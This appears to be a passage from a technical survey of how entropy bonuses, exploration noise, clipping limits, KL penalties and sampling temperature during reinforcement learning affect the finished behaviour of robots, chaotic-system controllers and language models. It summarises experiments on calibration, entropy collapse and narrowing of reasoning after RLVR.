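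### When the bonus ends before training does

Engineers often lower α as training goes on. Massiani and colleagues advise against this when robustness matters. Their advice assumes that robustness fades along with the bonus, which they didn't test because they kept α fixed in their experiments.

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) removed the entropy bonus partway through training. They used PPO to control two chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly: the Lorenz system, three linked equations that began as a simplified model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which can describe an unstable flame front. They trained ten agents at each of five starting values of the entropy coefficient, including zero. The coefficient fell steadily to zero over the first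 quarter of training, so all the agents had the same objective after that.

The agents trained on exact observations. The researchers then tested them with random noise added to the observations and measured the fractional rise in cost, so a rise from 100 to 130 scored 0.3. On the Lorenz system, agents that had started with a larger bonus generally coped better with the noise. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a moderate bonus helped, but the largest one made the agents more sensitive again.

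The bonus therefore had an effect that lasted through at least 750,000 further steps of ordinary training. This is more direct evidence of persistence than the pendulum and hopper results. The agents may have kept an early habit of the kind Ahmed and colleagues found on their five-by-five grid. It is less likely that they were seeking states with more options, because the PPO library in this experiment normally gives no credit for future entropy. The paper doesn't state whether the agents followed their mean action or sampled during the tests, so leftover randomness in the policies may account for part of the difference.

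Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for the entropy bonus's effect in the networks' weights. Each network layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and the product of the layers' largest stretches limits how much the output can change. If two layers each stretch differences by at most 3, an error of 0.1 in the observation changes the action by at most 0.9, compared with 0.4 if each stretches them by at most 2. The agents that coped better with noise tended to have smaller products, and the product rose again for the largest bonus on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. This fits the idea that some early randomness leads to a smoother policy, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change the weights directly.

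They were following up a question from Ahmed and colleagues, who asked why policies with more entropy sometimes end up better. In 2019 that team trained simulated walking robots with a fixed amount of random variation in their actions, measured by its standard deviation σ, then tested them with σ = 0. On the hopper and on Walker, a two-legged robot, the final policies from the noisier settings earned 2 to 8 times as much reward as those trained at σ = 0.1. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, all settings ended with similar rewards.

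Random variation helps by smoothing the training objective. The agent maximises its average return over many slightly different actions, so a narrow dip between two good policies can disappear from the average. Ahmed and colleagues examined one poor hopper policy by changing its parameters in many random directions. Without action noise, the objective curved downwards in about 85% of the directions, as it would around a local peak. With noise at σ = 1, almost all of that curvature was too small to detect, and the objective rose steadily along a straight line through the parameters to a much better policy. They found no such line on HalfCheetah, where changing σ had little effect on the objective. Smoothing also made training steadier on the hopper and Walker, where the best learning rate was ten times as high at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.1.

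Blurring can also hide a narrow peak that the agent should find. In the toy problem from Zhang and colleagues, the good state rewards only actions within 0.1 of zero. An agent that aims at zero with σ = 0.1 succeeds 68% of the time and averages −5.7 there, worse than the −1 it would get in the bad state. The good state is better only when σ is below about 0.06. Fixed action noise can therefore lead an agent to avoid tasks that need precision, even when its objective has no entropy bonus.

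### Why random steps rarely reach distant rewards

In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) use "dithering" to mean exploration that randomly changes the actions an agent currently rates best. They object that it wastes effort because the agent keeps trying actions it already knows are bad. The term describes how an agent trains and doesn't imply that the finished agent will be indecisive.

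Dithering also makes it hard to get anywhere new. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, tested this on a chain of N states. The agent starts near the left end, where there is a small reward, and has to keep moving right to reach a much larger one at the other end. Random steps mostly cancel out, and nothing along the way tells the agent that it is getting closer. For methods that don't plan their exploration over several steps, learning the best policy takes at least about

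99 + 2^(N−11)

episodes on average. (The 99 is there because the test required a hundred perfect episodes.) That comes to 611 episodes for a chain of 20 states and more than 524,000 for one of 30.

Their alternative, bootstrapped DQN, keeps several estimates of the value of each action. It picks one at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, so an estimate that happens to be high for the right-hand side can lead the agent all the way there. Osband and colleagues also tested a version with the same network and the same variety of estimates that picked a new estimate at every step. That version failed on long chains because it didn't stick with one estimate.

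On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% sooner than ordinary DQN, a Q-learning method that explores with ε-greedy choices. However, the two methods' best scores were about equal. Osband and colleagues suggest that dithering does well on many of these games because small rewards guide the agent to larger ones.

Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, found a simpler way to make exploration persistent. In ordinary ε-greedy exploration with A possible actions, the chance of any particular run of k random actions is

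(ε/A)^k

If an agent has four actions and picks one at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), the probability of ten random moves in a row in a given direction is about 10⁻¹⁶. Dabney and colleagues let the agent pick a random action and repeat it for n steps, where the probability of each n is proportional to 1/n². Most repeats are short, but about 6% last ten steps or more, so each time the agent chooses what to do, it has about a 1 in 600 chance of starting such a run in a given direction.

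Adding this rule to R2D2, a strong Q-learning agent with a memory, raised its median score on 57 Atari games from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human level and cut its average shortfall against human players by about a quarter. An alternative that rewarded the agent for unfamiliar experiences often did better on the hardest games to explore, but it lowered the median to 11.1.

Repetition can also keep an agent walking into a wall for thousands of steps. Dabney and colleagues expect it to do worse than ordinary ε-greedy exploration in a maze with many turns or on a grid full of mines.

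### Does dithering outlast training?

In these Q-learning agents, the random moves are separate from the learned values, so setting ε to zero removes the dithering. If dithering during training kept an agent from finding the large reward on the chain, the agent will then go straight to the small one every time.

A policy gradient agent is harder to separate from its exploration, because the randomness is part of the policy it learns. If a robot's mean action stays constant and it adds independent noise with standard deviation σ at each step, its action changes by about 1.4σ (root mean square) from one step to the next, and the robot looks jerky. It would move perfectly smoothly if it followed the mean action instead. If another robot still moved jerkily when following its mean action, that jerkiness would be learned, though not necessarily because of exploration.

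Comparing a robot's reward with and without sampling doesn't show whether it moves more smoothly without sampling, since its reward can become steadier while its movement stays just as jerky. Ahmed and colleagues expected their robots to do better without sampling (σ = 0), but they measured reward, not smoothness.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) comes closer to measuring jerkiness. The researchers recorded the movements of simulated robots and ran the recordings through bzip2, an ordinary compression program, because repetitive movements compress into smaller files. They also plotted the robots' actions over time. On a walking task, soft actor-critic produced the most erratic gait of the four methods they compared.

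Their own method penalises the entropy of the whole sequence of actions. A second network tries to work out each action from the previous action and from the robot's state before and after it. The reward becomes

r + α log q(action | previous action, state before, state after)

where q is the probability that this network gives to the action the robot took, and α here is the weight of the penalty and not an entropy coefficient. The robot loses reward when its actions are hard to work out. With this penalty its gait settled into a regular cycle, and its files were the smallest of the four. Raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 halved the file size on the walking task.

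The method is built on soft actor-critic and keeps the usual entropy bonus. This bonus only partly conflicts with the method's penalty on variation, because the second network receives the state after the action. The penalty for a random action is small if the network can infer the action from its effect on the robot's body. The robot can therefore vary its actions somewhat, but it is still penalised for variation that its movements don't explain.

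You and colleagues did not vary the ordinary entropy bonus, so their results can't show that it made soft actor-critic erratic. The task or the network could also have caused any jerkiness, and if the robots sampled their actions during the recordings, some of it would be sampling noise. The results from the two chaotic systems give a reason to expect the bonus to make behaviour less erratic, since a moderate early bonus was associated with networks that react less sharply to small changes in what they observe.

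The regular gaits were also somewhat sturdier. When the researchers made the robots 50% heavier, those trained with the new penalty kept 80% of their reward, compared with 73% for those trained with plain soft actor-critic. In the pendulum and hopper experiments, a larger entropy bonus made the agents more robust but lowered their reward. The robots with regular gaits, by contrast, scored higher on average than those trained with soft actor-critic on all six tasks, even when nothing disturbed them.

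## Experiments on language models: confidence, variety and coherence when the settings change

Researchers can observe a training setting's lasting effects more directly in language models than in robots, because anyone with the trained weights can read off the probability of every token. Several teams have used this to study how changing one training setting at a time affects the finished model's confidence, variety and coherence.

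### The entropy bonus and confidence

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on about 17,000 problems. They used GRPO with no KL penalty and tested entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. A negative coefficient rewards the model for being predictable. Entropy collapsed with a coefficient of 0 and fell further at −0.001. It fell less at 0.001, and at 0.002 it kept rising late in training. The variety of wording in the answers closely followed entropy.

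Confidence followed the same order. By the team's measure, the model trained at −0.001 was the most overconfident and the worst calibrated, and both problems lessened with each increase in the setting, up to 0.002.

Jin and colleagues measured calibration by sorting each model's answers into right and wrong and averaging the log-probability per token in each group. They count a model as well calibrated if it gives right answers clearly higher probabilities than wrong ones, whereas the usual measure compares a model's stated probabilities with how often it is right. After ordinary GRPO training, they found that models were more confident in both right and wrong answers, and that this confidence was less useful for telling the two apart. In a hypothetical example, the averages might be −0.2 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones before training, and −0.02 and −0.04 afterwards.

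Some of it follows from arithmetic, though. When a model samples at τ = 1, the average log-probability of its own tokens is minus its entropy, so any training that lowers entropy must raise the probability of the answers it gives. The gap between right and wrong answers has to shrink too. If entropy is 0.02 nats per token and half the answers are wrong, the wrong ones can average no lower than about −0.04, even if the right ones are certain. The experiment therefore shows that the coefficient controls how much probability the model puts on its wrong answers, but not that its confidence exceeds its accuracy. To test that, one could find the most common of the 64 answers that the team sampled for each question and compare its share of the samples with how often it is right.

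The differences are in the weights, although greedy decoding would hide most of them. Jin and colleagues did not train the four models further without a bonus, so it is unknown how long the differences would last. Some evidence suggests that they extend beyond mathematics. Training also made the model less uncertain about the wording of prompts from an instruction-following test it had never trained on, though the effect was larger for mathematics prompts. A positive coefficient preserved more of that uncertainty. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, also became more confident in both right and wrong answers after GRPO, and the gap between the two narrowed.

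A reward for entropy does not always raise entropy. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that models tend to check themselves and correct errors at points of high entropy. They therefore added an entropy term to each token's advantage, and blocked its gradient so that the term would not directly spread out the probabilities. When Jin and colleagues tried this method, entropy ended slightly lower than with plain GRPO, at 0.017 instead of 0.018. This is probably because the method gives extra credit to tokens chosen at uncertain points, and reinforcing those tokens reduces the uncertainty.

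### Clipping, repeated updates and narrow data

The same team varied settings that engineers rarely think of as exploration settings. GRPO collects a batch of answers and can split it into several parts, updating the model once on each. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated policy, so the clipping limits start to matter. The table gives the final entropy and the test scores in percent. The mathematics columns average five benchmarks, and "average" is the share of all 64 sampled answers that were right. The code and instruction columns show the same kind of average on tasks outside the training data.

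| Training | Entropy | Maths, average | Maths, pass@64 | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 3.6 | 22.7 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 | 30.2 |
| Four updates, both limits 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| Four updates, upper limit 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 | 31.4 |
| Four updates, lower limit 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 | 11.4 | 28.1 |
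| Four updates, lower limit 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| Four updates, no clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 | 9.4 | 30.5 |
| Four updates, entropy held near its start | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 | 29.7 |

Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 left the model with thirty times as much entropy, and raising the lower limit by the same amount reduced entropy a little. Both results agree with the proof by Park and colleagues. Entropy fell by 85% when the number of updates per batch rose from one to four, but with the upper limit at 0.28, extra updates made entropy rise faster. Repeated updates seem to amplify the effect of clipping on entropy, whether that effect is an increase or a decrease.

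These large changes in entropy barely changed the average score in mathematics, while pass@64 ranged from about 68% to 74%. That range warrants some caution because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a single problem on either one changes the average pass@64 by two-thirds of a percentage point.

Narrow training data had a similar effect. Jin and colleagues grouped similar problems and trained a model on 616 problems from the nine largest groups, with one update per batch. The average score was 45.1%, slightly above the 44.1% from all 17,000 problems, but entropy fell to 0.024 and pass@64 to 69.6%. In four of five comparisons, a subset of similar problems led to lower entropy than a random subset of the same size.

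Higher entropy looked less beneficial outside mathematics. The two models with the most entropy in the table had the lowest code scores of all the trained models, about half the default's. The team sampled every test answer at τ = 1, where one stray token can break a program, so some of this gap may be random noise that a lower sampling temperature would remove. Higher entropy went with better instruction-following for Qwen but worse for Llama, so lower scores outside mathematics are not a general rule.

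High entropy also did not stop the model from losing good answers it used to find on other tasks. Before training, Qwen followed 80% of the test instructions in at least one of 64 attempts. After training on mathematics, this fell to 70% with the default settings, 66% with the raised upper limit, and 62% when the team trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. The last of these ended with entropy at 0.88, the highest of any run.

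### Does a model have to spend entropy to improve?

Cui and colleagues thought that improvement came at entropy's expense. Cui and colleagues fitted their training runs with the law

R = −a·e^H + b

where R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants. Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 1. At H = 0.4 the score is 0.25, at H = 0.1 it is 0.45, and at H = 0 it reaches its ceiling of 0.5. Three-quarters of the entropy has then bought nearly 80% of the available improvement, and there is little left to spend. The law fits the early rush that Cui and colleagues saw in their 11 models, which made most of their gains while entropy was falling fastest.

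If the law described a real constraint, a model whose entropy returned to its starting value would also return to its starting score. Jin and colleagues tested a close version of this prediction. Before training, they measured the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts as 0.37 nats. During training, they applied an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below that level, increasing the bonus's weight while entropy stayed too low and reducing it once entropy recovered. Entropy fell sharply at first, then rose again and hovered around its starting level.

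Accuracy still kept rising, from 10% to 34% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, while the run without the bonus levelled off and finished at 31%. The 3-point difference between the two trained models is small for 30 problems, but a 24-point gain at roughly constant entropy is far larger than the law allows.

The team got its best average mathematics score, 45.7%, in another run that held entropy near 0.2, this time without an entropy bonus. Instead, it reduced the weight of tokens with positive advantages whenever entropy fell too low, because those tokens were the main cause of collapse. A model trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage ended with an entropy of 0.015.

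Results from Cui's own remedies also don't fit the law. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library that the team used, describes a method called KL-Cov, which limits updates to the tokens that do most to reduce entropy. When entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO training, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were still higher with KL-Cov than with GRPO, at 40.6% compared with 38.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 52.2% compared with 45.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

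The equation is better read as describing runs in which nobody controls entropy. In those runs, accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first, partly because a model that stops giving wrong answers has fewer answers to spread its probability over. A forecast based on the curve may work well until someone changes the training method.

### Collapse caused by rounding

Rounding error may have contributed to some reported collapses. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that common training software uses to save memory. The format covers a wide range of values but stores few significant digits. A token with probability 0.0001 has a log-probability of about −9.2, and near that value bfloat16 numbers are 1/16 apart. The ratio between the token's new and old probabilities, which PPO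 and GRPO compare with the clipping limits, therefore changes in steps of about 6%.

The rounding errors cancel on average in the logarithm but not in the ratio, because exp(x) exceeds 1 by more than exp(−x) falls short of it. The computed ratio is therefore slightly too high on average, so good tokens reach the upper limit too early and bad tokens reach the lower limit too late. This is like setting a wider limit below than above, which reduces entropy.

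Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday digital tasks with software tools. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose raised upper clipping limit is meant to preserve entropy, but entropy still collapsed. When they kept the same algorithm but computed the probability ratio at full precision and switched training to float16, a number format with finer steps, entropy rose rapidly. Because they made both changes together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

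Rounding can't explain every loss of entropy. RLOO updates only once on each batch, so the old and new policies are identical at the time of the update and there is nothing to clip. It still lost some entropy, though much less than GRPO, which lost nearly 90%. More precise arithmetic might change the entropies measured within one set of software, such as those for Jin's four coefficients, but probably not their order. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, since two teams can run the same algorithm and see entropy move in opposite directions.

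With the arithmetic fixed, plain RLOO, with no entropy bonus or other explicit entropy control, also produced the team's best agent. This 32-billion-parameter model completed 79% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

### What a collapsed model can still learn

Petrenko and colleagues also tested how models respond to further training on a second task, which few other experiments do. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, then trained the best version further on AppWorld. They also ran the tasks in the opposite order. In both orders, models trained with GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed, did poorly on the second task. Models trained with DAPO did better, and those trained with the team's own method, REPO, did better still. The curves are averages of three runs.

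REPO changes the advantage of each token to

A − β · (log π(a|s) − average log π)

where β here is the strength of the correction and not a KL weight. In a state where the policy is split 0.8/0.2, β = 0.1 takes 0.03 from the likely token's advantage and adds 0.11 to the unlikely one's. The version in this experiment, REPO-R, rescales the correction so that rare right tokens gain more and rare wrong ones lose less, on average. A controller doubles or halves its strength to keep entropy at its initial level. Because REPO-R is GRPO with this one addition, the comparison between them is a fairly clean test of entropy control.

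GRPO may have done badly on the second task because the model had lost the ability to learn new tasks, which would count as a lasting trait, or because GRPO was still suppressing exploration. The experiment seems to have kept each model on its own training method for the second task, which would leave both explanations open. Training every model on the second task with the same method would separate them.

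Within a single task, the team found that total entropy over the run predicted test accuracy better than entropy at the end did. Runs that differed in entropy only during the last few steps performed about equally well. This suggests that early variety matters because of what it helps the model find, much as the early bonus did for Ahmed's agents on their grid. The correlation is weak support for this, though, because it includes checkpoints from different stages of training, and total entropy can only grow during a run while accuracy usually grows too.

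### Too much randomness in long answers

An entropy bonus can also make a language model worse, and longer answers make this more likely. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using PPO with entropy coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and varied the maximum length of its answers. On competition mathematics, the two smaller coefficients helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, all three made the model worse.

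The effect was larger on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, the smaller coefficients raised the score and the largest, 0.01, lowered it by 30 percentage points. With 512 tokens, the model without a bonus scored 64.12%, and the largest coefficient lowered that by 64.1 points, leaving almost no puzzles solved.

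Huang, Lu and colleagues blame the size of the vocabulary, since an entropy bonus also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense in the sentence. If these take a total share ε of the probability at each step, an answer of T tokens avoids them all with probability

(1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.001, the chance that a response contains no randomly chosen tokens is 60% for 512 tokens and under 2% for 4,096. A robot can often recover from a bad action, but one nonsensical step can spoil the rest of a calculation.

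During testing, the models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. That rule would exclude nonsense tokens with a combined share of 0.1%, yet even the mildest bonus failed to help on long answers. Stray tokens during the test are therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss. More likely, the models learned less because so many of their training answers went wrong, and careful sampling afterwards doesn't repair that damage.

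Their remedy, trust region entropy (TRE), gives the bonus only for spreading probability among tokens that are already plausible under the model, which in one version means the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. At a coefficient of 0.001, TRE raised the small model's Countdown score from 64.1% to 67.0%, whereas an ordinary bonus with the same coefficient lowered it to 63.2%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary bonus changed the mathematics and Countdown scores by about 0.2 points or less. The team tested each model only on the kind of task it was trained on.

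### Oscillation and runaway entropy

Training an agent to act over many turns adds a further difficulty, because the same weights choose its actions in every turn. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models on ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Episodes could last more than 30 turns, with a reward only at the end. Under PPO, entropy swung up and down and the reward stagnated.

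In one experiment, the entropy bonus had more weight in early turns than in late ones, so that the agent would explore first and then settle down. Entropy in the early turns hardly changed, and the agents did worse than with the same weight in every turn. This is an example of an exploration setting affecting behaviour it was not aimed at. An update meant to increase exploration in turn 2 also changes the parameters that the agent uses in turn 30.

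The EPO method keeps an even entropy bonus and adds a penalty whenever a token's entropy moves outside a band around the average of all past training steps. It raised PPO's average success on ScienceWorld from 38% to 97%. An entropy bonus without the band levelled off at 50% to 60%, so most of the improvement came from the band. EPO helped less in the other tests. Ordinary GRPO already reached 82% on ScienceWorld, and EPO added two points. On ALFWorld, EPO raised GRPO from 63% to 76% and PPO from 72% to 73%.

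Xu and colleagues also tested unseen variants of the tasks, where PPO's success on ScienceWorld rose from 39% to 96%. These variants belong to the same categories as the training tasks, so the result shows that the skill carries over to similar problems but provides little evidence about temperament. The agent's entropy went up and down from one training step to the next, but this doesn't show whether the finished agent changed course within an episode.

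YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) reported in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* that entropy rose sharply when reward collapsed. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and deliberately chose DAPO settings under which training broke down. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed that low for at least ten steps.

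To test whether entropy mattered to the collapse, they estimated how much each token's update would change entropy, using the first-order formula that Wang and colleagues also derived. Removing the updates that would raise entropy most kept training stable in all four combinations of model and dataset. When a two-sided filter also removed the updates that would lower entropy most, training collapsed even earlier than with no filter. For Gemma on one mathematics dataset, it collapsed after about 500 steps with no filter and 250 with the two-sided filter. The stability of the one-sided filter can't be due to training on fewer updates, because the two-sided filter removes more updates and does worse.

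The stability may have a drawback, because the filter discards some updates that teach a model rare good moves. If a policy is split 0.8/0.2 and the unlikely token turns out to be right, an update with an advantage of 1 has an estimated effect of +0.355, leaving out the learning rate. The filter removes anything above 0.1 or 0.2, so it discards this update. YSS and colleagues measured stability through reward and entropy during training, so it is unclear whether the stable models were also narrower.

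Attempts to prevent collapse may cause some of these explosions. DAPO's raised upper clipping limit pushes entropy up, and Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy rise out of control in some DAPO runs. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the engineer Luv Verma (2026) describes both problems across five versions of one search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third. In the fourth, raising the upper clipping limit was not enough by itself. The fifth used Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on a few of the tokens that most reduce entropy, and entropy oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts.

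Verma's log illustrates how easily a fix for one problem can cause the opposite problem. It follows single runs of a single agent, so it can't show which change was responsible. Verma acknowledges such pitfalls, and describes an evaluation that ranked the models differently when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

### Sampling temperature during training

Users usually choose the sampling temperature of a finished model, but during training the temperature also affects which answers the model learns from. In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics using GRPO, once with a low sampling temperature (usually 0.3) and once with a high one (usually 1.2). They then tested all the models at a temperature of 0.6.

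The differences were small. Across six benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 66.5% after training at the low temperature and 67.0% after training at the high one. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 65.1% and 66.2%. Scores on individual benchmarks moved in both directions. An entropy bonus had a similarly small effect on the smaller model, which scored 67.8% with a coefficient of 0.0001 and 66.7% with 0.001.

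Testing models at a common temperature is a good way to look for a lasting effect, but accuracy is a poor measure of confidence, which training probably changes too. When the update uses the same temperature as the sampling, training shapes the model's probabilities at that temperature. If one model learns to give two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at τ = 1.2, and another learns the same probabilities at τ = 0.3, then at τ = 0.6 the first gives them 0.99 and 0.01 and the second 0.75 and 0.25. The model trained at the higher temperature, which explored more, would therefore look more confident when tested at an ordinary temperature.

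Real training won't bring both models to the same split, so an experiment would have to check this possibility. Still, the possibility shows that training a model at a high temperature need not leave it with a habit of hedging. The check would only require reading the token probabilities of Lin's finished models at one fixed temperature.

Lin and colleagues got larger gains by mixing temperatures. Their method, temperature-grouped reinforcement learning, draws one answer at τ = 0.3 and three at τ = 1.2 for each problem. It uses the low-temperature answer only for comparison. If the high-temperature answers do better, their advantages rise, and the method gives most of the credit to tokens whose probabilities depend most on temperature. With this method, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% and the larger one 70.2%.

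They also trained separate models for programming and for text-based agent tasks, where the method again generally did better than competing methods. Each model was tested on the kind of task it had trained on. The comparison of low and high temperatures covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether training at a higher temperature changes how a model behaves on other kinds of task.

### The form and weight of the KL penalty

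There is less evidence about the KL penalty, partly because many teams have stopped using it. The main runs by Cui's team, the runs by Jin's team and the TRE experiments all set its weight to zero. Petrenko and colleagues cite several earlier findings that the penalty limits how much a model can learn, and Cui and colleagues found that a larger weight steadied entropy but lowered accuracy. GX-Chen and colleagues varied the weight in their 1-or-2 task, but measured the model's answers only on that task.

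KL-Cov penalises only the tokens with a high covariance between probability and advantage, the quantity that drives entropy down in Cui's account. The version that Huang, Lu and colleagues tested selects a fifth of the tokens and compares the model with the policy that produced the current batch. This slows the model's sharpest changes without tying it to a fixed reference such as the original model.

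KL-Cov usually improves a model's score slightly on its training task. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it raised the small model's score by 1.2 points on mathematics and 2.4 on Countdown, and the larger model's by 0.3 and 1.0. verl reports larger gains for the 32-billion-parameter model, including a rise from 21.8% to 36.8% on AIME 2024, but lists results only for mathematics.

Jin and colleagues tested KL-Cov on other tasks, with mixed results. Compared with plain GRPO at four updates per batch, it raised entropy from 0.018 to 0.197. In mathematics, it raised pass@64 from 71.3% to 74.4% but lowered the average score from 45.0% to 43.5%. The average fell from 12.4% to 7.6% on code and rose from 29.8% to 30.8% on instruction-following. The penalty therefore made the model more varied but less reliable at mathematics and code, at least when sampled at τ = 1.

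It is also unclear how much the careful choice of tokens matters. For comparison with Clip-Cov, the same team blocked updates on the same number of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. The average mathematics score was 44.9% with the random selection and 45.0% with Clip-Cov, although Clip-Cov kept more entropy and had a higher pass@64 (75.8% against 73.1%). On code and instruction-following combined, the two methods were within half a point of each other on both measures.

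## Measurements on trained language models: narrowness, hesitation and risk

Experiments that change one exploration setting at a time have mostly measured a language model's accuracy, entropy and confidence. Evidence on other traits, such as indecision and attitude to risk, comes mainly from studies that measure existing models or compare a model before and after a whole stage of training. These studies can show roughly when a trait appeared, but not that an exploration setting caused it, because the reward, the data and the number of updates changed too.

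### Fewer approaches after RLVR

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict people's preferences. In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but gave much less varied answers.

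A loss of variety hardly matters if it affects only a model's wording. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked in *BODHI* whether RLVR also makes a model less likely to take different lines of reasoning. AI companies rarely release the intermediate versions needed for this comparison, so the researchers trained their own. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B on 50,000 solutions written by a stronger model (distillation), then trained them further with RLVR on mathematics problems. Their comparison starts from the distilled models, so it leaves out any narrowing that distillation caused. For two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-32B, they compared a distilled version with one that had gone through reinforcement learning instead.

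To find places where reasoning can branch, the researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 competition problems from a range of leading models. They split the solutions into steps and had a language model merge the steps that made the same point. This produced a tree for each problem, which forks wherever solutions that had matched so far diverge. Two people checked 100 of the merges and found five errors.

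At each fork, the researchers gave the model under test the shared beginning and two possible continuations. They computed the average log-probability per token of each continuation, s₁ and s₂, and turned these into shares:

exp(s₁) / [ exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ]

The entropy of the two shares, called candidate preference entropy, is at most 0.69. If the average log-probabilities per token are −0.5 and −1.0, the shares are 62% and 38% and the entropy is 0.66. Averaging over tokens greatly understates the model's preference. With continuations of 100 tokens each, the same averages make the first e⁵⁰ times as likely as the second. This entropy is useful for comparing two models on identical text, but it doesn't measure how often either model would take each route.

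Preference entropy between different approaches was lower after RLVR than after distillation in all four model families, so RLVR narrows more than a model's style. Entropy was also lower between two wordings of the same step, except in Qwen3.5-9B, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. In three of the four families, the drop was larger for different approaches than for different wordings, though the evidence for this was weak in Qwen3-8B (p = 0.11).

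The team also let the models write freely, sampling 128 continuations at each of 200 forks and grouping them by meaning. After RLVR, Qwen3-8B produced an average of 2.3 fewer distinct continuations per fork, and Gemma produced 8.0 fewer. The share of the most common continuation rose by 3 percentage points in Qwen and 7 in Gemma. This narrowing is real but fairly modest, and some of the lost continuations may have been wrong, in which case losing them did no harm. The test with fixed continuations is more worrying in this respect, because every branch in the trees came from a solution that reached the right answer.

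### Mazes, walls and dead ends

Mazes make it easier to separate good variety from bad because the only moves are up, down, left and right, so two different answers always mean two different routes. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and the smaller SmolLM3-3B on 30,000 solutions written by a program, then trained both with RLVR on 12,000 mazes. Across 1,000 attempts per maze, the entropy of the squares visited fell from 2.34 to 1.81 for Qwen and from 1.93 to 1.61 for SmolLM3.

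Part of this fall comes from better play. In a corridor with only one way forward, a competent model should have almost no entropy, and RLVR lowered entropy there too. To test whether legal routes had also become rarer, the team restricted the moves that Qwen could make while sampling at τ = 1. The table shows the share of 500 mazes that it solved.

| Restriction | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
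| None | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| One move on the shortest route blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Before RLVR, the model failed mostly because it walked into walls. Once the researchers made that impossible, it solved far more mazes than the RLVR model, even though the RLVR model had done better without this help. RLVR must therefore have taken probability away from useful legal moves as well as illegal ones. In the last row, blocking the shortest route cut success by half before RLVR and by about two-thirds after it, but this is weaker evidence because the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the two drops differ.

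The narrower models were more likely to turn back from dead ends, although one might expect them to be more stubborn. The team placed the models at about 2,500 dead ends, where the only useful move was to go back, and measured the probability of that move. It rose from 6% before RLVR to 17% afterwards in SmolLM3, and from 0.7% to 15% in Qwen. Qwen still gave the backward move zero probability at 1,824 of the dead ends, so its average at the others was above 50%.

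The models probably started low because they learned from solutions written by a program that already had the correct route. Such a program would not enter dead ends, so its solutions would have given the models few chances to learn how to leave one. RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, including its mistakes. If this explanation is right, the gain comes from practice on a wider range of situations and has little to do with how random the policy was.

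The researchers found a similar result in mathematics. They inserted an irrelevant step from another problem into a half-finished solution and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The success rate was 4% to 7% higher after RLVR in three model families and 29% higher in Qwen2.5-32B. However, a model that is better at mathematics in general would also do better on this test.

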